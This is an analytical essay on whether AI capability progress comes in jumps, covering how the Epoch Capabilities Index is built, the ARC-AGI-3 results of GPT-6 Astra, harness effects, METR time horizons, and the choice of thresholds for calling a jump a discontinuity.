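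The existence of Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on programming did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though they might spend this way even if the training generalised well.

Gemini 3's nineteen records came from one advance in a deep world, but in a contingent world they could have come from several, and counting one event per release would miss some of those advances. Even then, the same company chose and paid for the projects and trained the model on the same hardware, so the records would count as far fewer than nineteen independent cases.

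### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Epoch uses the common factor to put models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. Their model is

score = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−α(C − D))]

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α determines how quickly the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer adjusts all the values of C, D and α together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

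This makes it possible to compare AI models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, their statistical model explained 71% of the variation on average. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index turns many benchmarks into one trend, but it doesn't fully correct for overlap. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. Ten near-copies of a programming test would therefore give programming more weight in the index, just as ten extra metrics for transatlantic messages would give messaging more weight in the AI Impacts rate. The benchmarks already lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Ho and colleagues suggest fitting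 the statistical model to individual questions instead, since splitting a benchmark doesn't change its questions. However, developers often publish only overall scores.

### A jump on one benchmark: GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, and about six weeks later Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes this as a "noticeable step-function change".

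By the AI Impacts method, Astra's jump came about three months early. The best score rose by about 7.4 points a month from late March to late July. At that pace, Astra's 32.5-point gain would have taken 4.4 months, but it took only 1.3.

However, this assumes a linear trend. The formula behind the Epoch index implies that a steady rise in capability produces an S-shaped curve of scores, which becomes a straight line when plotted as log odds, log[score ÷ (100 − score)]. On that scale, the best result rose from −5.29 to −0.84 in the first four months, or 1.11 a month. Astra reached 0.52, a gain of 1.36, which would have taken about 1.2 months at that rate. Astra was therefore almost exactly on schedule, and whether there was a discontinuity depends on the choice of scale. Both calculations rely on only two earlier points, one of them a score close to zero, so the trend was hardly well formed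 in either case.

The size of the jump also depends on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which lets the model keep its hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. Across the two harnesses and different amounts of reasoning, Astra has twelve scores, ranging from 17.5% to 99.9%.

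A change of harness can create an apparent jump without any new model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a July case with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that this model scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. Comparing that 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% would mix an improvement in models with a change in harness.

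On the Epoch index, Astra was close to the trend. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, so at that pace the best score would have reached 166.8 by Astra's release. Astra scored 167. If we start instead from the last record before Astra, which was Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in June, Astra was about a month ahead of the trend. Fable's score has a 90% interval from 159 to 166, so a one-month lead is well within the margin of error.

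Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI has since replaced the model with GPT-6.2 Astra. Later models can improve on the 62.7% score in the standard harness by at most 37.3 points, so the benchmark can't show many more jumps.

### Why a benchmark can jump when the index does not

No benchmark can measure progress below its floor or above its ceiling. Ho and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath even though GPT-2 was much more capable. When models become good enough to answer some questions, the score seems to rise suddenly because the benchmark didn't measure the earlier progress.

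Between a benchmark's floor and ceiling, the slope of its curve affects how fast scores rise. Epoch AI explains that when the curve is steep, a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score, and the benchmark soon saturates, meaning that the best models score near the maximum. At the same rate of progress, 14 index points a year, a rise from 10% to 90% takes less than four months (4.4 points) if the slope parameter α is 1 per index point, but about 19 months (22 points) if α is 0.2.

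Steep curves are common when a task has many steps and a model has to get all of them right. If a model completes each step with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes ten steps with probability p¹⁰:

| Success on each step | Success on the ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A dispute over "emergent abilities" in 2022 and 2023 was largely about this effect. Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models seemed to acquire some abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, suddenly as the models got larger. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. A test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer can show a sudden rise, while one that measures how close the answer is can show steady improvement in the same models.

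The jump on the stricter metric is still real. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and someone relying on a model's arithmetic cares about correct answers. The smoother metric is useful mainly because it might have given warning of the jump. The two sides were partly discussing different metrics, as in the dispute over GPT-3 and perplexity.

ARC-AGI-3 may have a similar threshold. ARC Prize found a "binary-like pattern" in which a leading model that has understood a game's rules usually finishes about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI models to need many more moves than people, even in games the models solved. Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. A modest improvement in working out rules could therefore turn failure into near-perfect play on many levels at once.

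#### How an index can hide a jump

An index smooths out these effects by combining benchmarks, but it can also hide a real jump. If one of 40 equally weighted benchmarks rose from 0% to 100%, the average would rise by only 2.5 points. The Epoch index is not a simple average, but it also gives each model a single capability score, so it treats an unusually good result on one benchmark mostly as an error in the fit. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified than Ho and colleagues' statistical model predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests vision. The index could therefore stay close to its trend even if a model suddenly became much better at one dangerous skill.

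Measurement error has a similar effect. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is about 6.4 points wide, or five and a half months of progress at the recent pace. A model several months ahead of schedule might therefore be hard to distinguish from one that is on schedule. In November 2026, Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian statistical model, which it says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty (*Our latest work*).

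Companies can also split a jump across several releases. A company with a model that is a year ahead can publish the whole improvement at once, producing one large jump, or publish weaker versions first, producing a series of small records. Its progress is the same either way, so the number of records is a poor measure of how jumpy AI research is.

Still, the index shows one fairly clear jump. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Between March 2023 and June 2024, the best index score had risen from 126.2 to 130.0, or about 3 points a year. o1-mini scored 136.6, which put it two years ahead of that trend. It was about 11 months ahead of the trend if we instead use Epoch's figure of 6 points a year for models without reasoning, which includes some later models. Scores from this period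 have wide uncertainty intervals, so the jump could be smaller than either estimate.

### Is the faster progress since 2024 one finding or two?

Progress on the index also sped up in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it accelerated by 90% in April, from about 8 points a year to 15. Epoch presents this as consistent with a 40% acceleration, in October 2024, in the time horizons that the research organisation METR publishes, which are a separate measure.

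A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a human professional would need. METR's original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Estimates for individual models are imprecise. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

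Two measures that speed up in the same year seem to confirm each other, but they have a lot in common:

- Both mostly measure the same leading models, so a change in how companies train those models affects both.
- Both depend heavily on programming and related technical skills, which developers have tried hard to improve.
- Both use a logistic curve to convert successes and failures into a single number for each model.
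- They may also share data. Epoch discusses METR's horizons in its comparison of benchmarks and says that the index uses each of the benchmarks compared as an input.

The two measures are also closely correlated across models. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line function of their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. If that relationship were exact, any acceleration in one measure would also appear in the other.

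The two measures may even share an error. As models improved, METR's results came to depend less on very short tasks and more on long ones, and Epoch's came to depend less on older benchmarks and more on newer tests of reasoning. One proposed explanation for the apparent acceleration is that the newer tasks separate good models from slightly better ones more sharply. If the statistical models don't fully allow for this, steady progress would look like an acceleration in both measures at about the same time.

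Ho and colleagues' tests are another reason for caution. In simulations where progress never sped up, their method for detecting accelerations falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. On the real data, it found a 1.95-fold increase, slightly below the threshold of 2 they had set.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the speed-up in four measures: the index, METR's horizons, a mathematics index, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Progress sped up on the first three, which were best described by two separate trends, with reasoning models jumping once and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. This resembles the AI Impacts trends, in which a change of pace usually coincided with a discontinuity.

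The count of three accelerating measures out of four again overstates the evidence, because the measures overlap. The mathematics index uses FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, which the main index also uses. Epoch notes that all three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by trial and error because computers can easily check the answers.

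WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could easily have gone undetected.

The evidence is therefore closer to one finding than to two. It supports the claim that leading models began to improve faster at mathematics and programming around 2024, but gives much less support to the claim that AI capabilities in general accelerated.

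Later evidence has the same weakness. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but its benchmark trend used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

Two versions of one measure can also agree partly because they share data. When METR introduced a new set of tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2019 was again 196 days. But METR (2026) explains that it had not retested the models from before 2023, so the new trend reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

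### Do time horizons grow in other domains?

Evidence from other kinds of task would help more. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and a separate set of data on Tesla's self-driving software. These were the results in mid-2025:

| Domain | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | About 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
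| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, although time horizons and growth rates differed widely across domains. For video questions, video length hardly affected difficulty, so a time horizon made little sense.

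The similar growth rates in software, mathematics and science aren't fully independent evidence, because many of the same models took these tests and METR took several sets of scores from Epoch, including those for mock mathematics contests. Self-driving is more independent, because it uses different software and METR measured it differently. It also improved much more slowly, which suggests that general progress in AI doesn't make every domain improve at the same rate. But the slower pace of this one domain doesn't show whether its jumps coincide with those of language models.

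METR's choice of domains may also bias its estimates of AI progress upward, much as AI Impacts' search for jumps biased its base rate. METR notes that designers might build benchmarks for tasks that models are likely to improve at soon, and that benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train for.

### Why a ten-year threshold does not suit AI benchmarks

AI Impacts' ten-year threshold works for ships and towers, whose records go back centuries, but Epoch AI finds that AI benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. If a benchmark has been rising by 50 points a year, even a leap from 0% to 100% would equal only two years of progress at the earlier rate. A ten-year jump is possible on a percentage scale only if the earlier pace was below 10 points a year.

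The opposite problem occurs when scores are near zero. If the best score rose from 0.1% to 0.2% in a year and then leapt to 30%, the jump would equal almost 300 years of progress on a linear trend, even though the first two scores might differ only by chance. Using the threshold would therefore miss almost every jump on benchmarks with substantial earlier progress and exaggerate jumps on those where models had barely started.

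Measures without a ceiling do not solve the problem. At one doubling every seven months, METR's time horizon would grow by a factor of about 145,000 in ten years. Starting from five hours, a model could then do tasks that would take a person more than 300 working years. The Epoch index would rise 140 points in ten years at its recent pace, over three times the gap between GPT-4 and Astra. Adding thirty such series to the AI Impacts collection would probably add thirty smooth trends and lower the overall rate of discontinuities, without showing that AI progresses smoothly in any sense that matters to forecasters.

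One alternative is to compare the size of a jump with the length of the trend before it:

| Event and metric | Size of jump | Length of earlier trend | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Great Eastern*, ship tonnage | 416 years | 218 years | 1.9 |
| o1-mini, Epoch index | 2 years | 1.3 years | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 3 months | 4 months | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Epoch index | 1 month | 21 months | 0.05 |

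On this measure, the first reasoning models look much more like the *Great Eastern* than the ten-year rule suggests. But a trend with only a few noisy points can produce a high ratio by chance. At Epoch's pace of 6 points a year, the figure for o1-mini would fall to 0.7.

It may be better to base the threshold on why jumps matter. If the worry is that one company will pull far ahead of the others, a jump matters when it is larger than the usual gap between them. In Ho and colleagues' data from 2025, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other. The best score was rising by 0.55 units a year, so that gap was about four and a half months of progress. A jump equal to one year of progress, a tenth of the AI Impacts threshold, would have put one company well ahead of its rivals.
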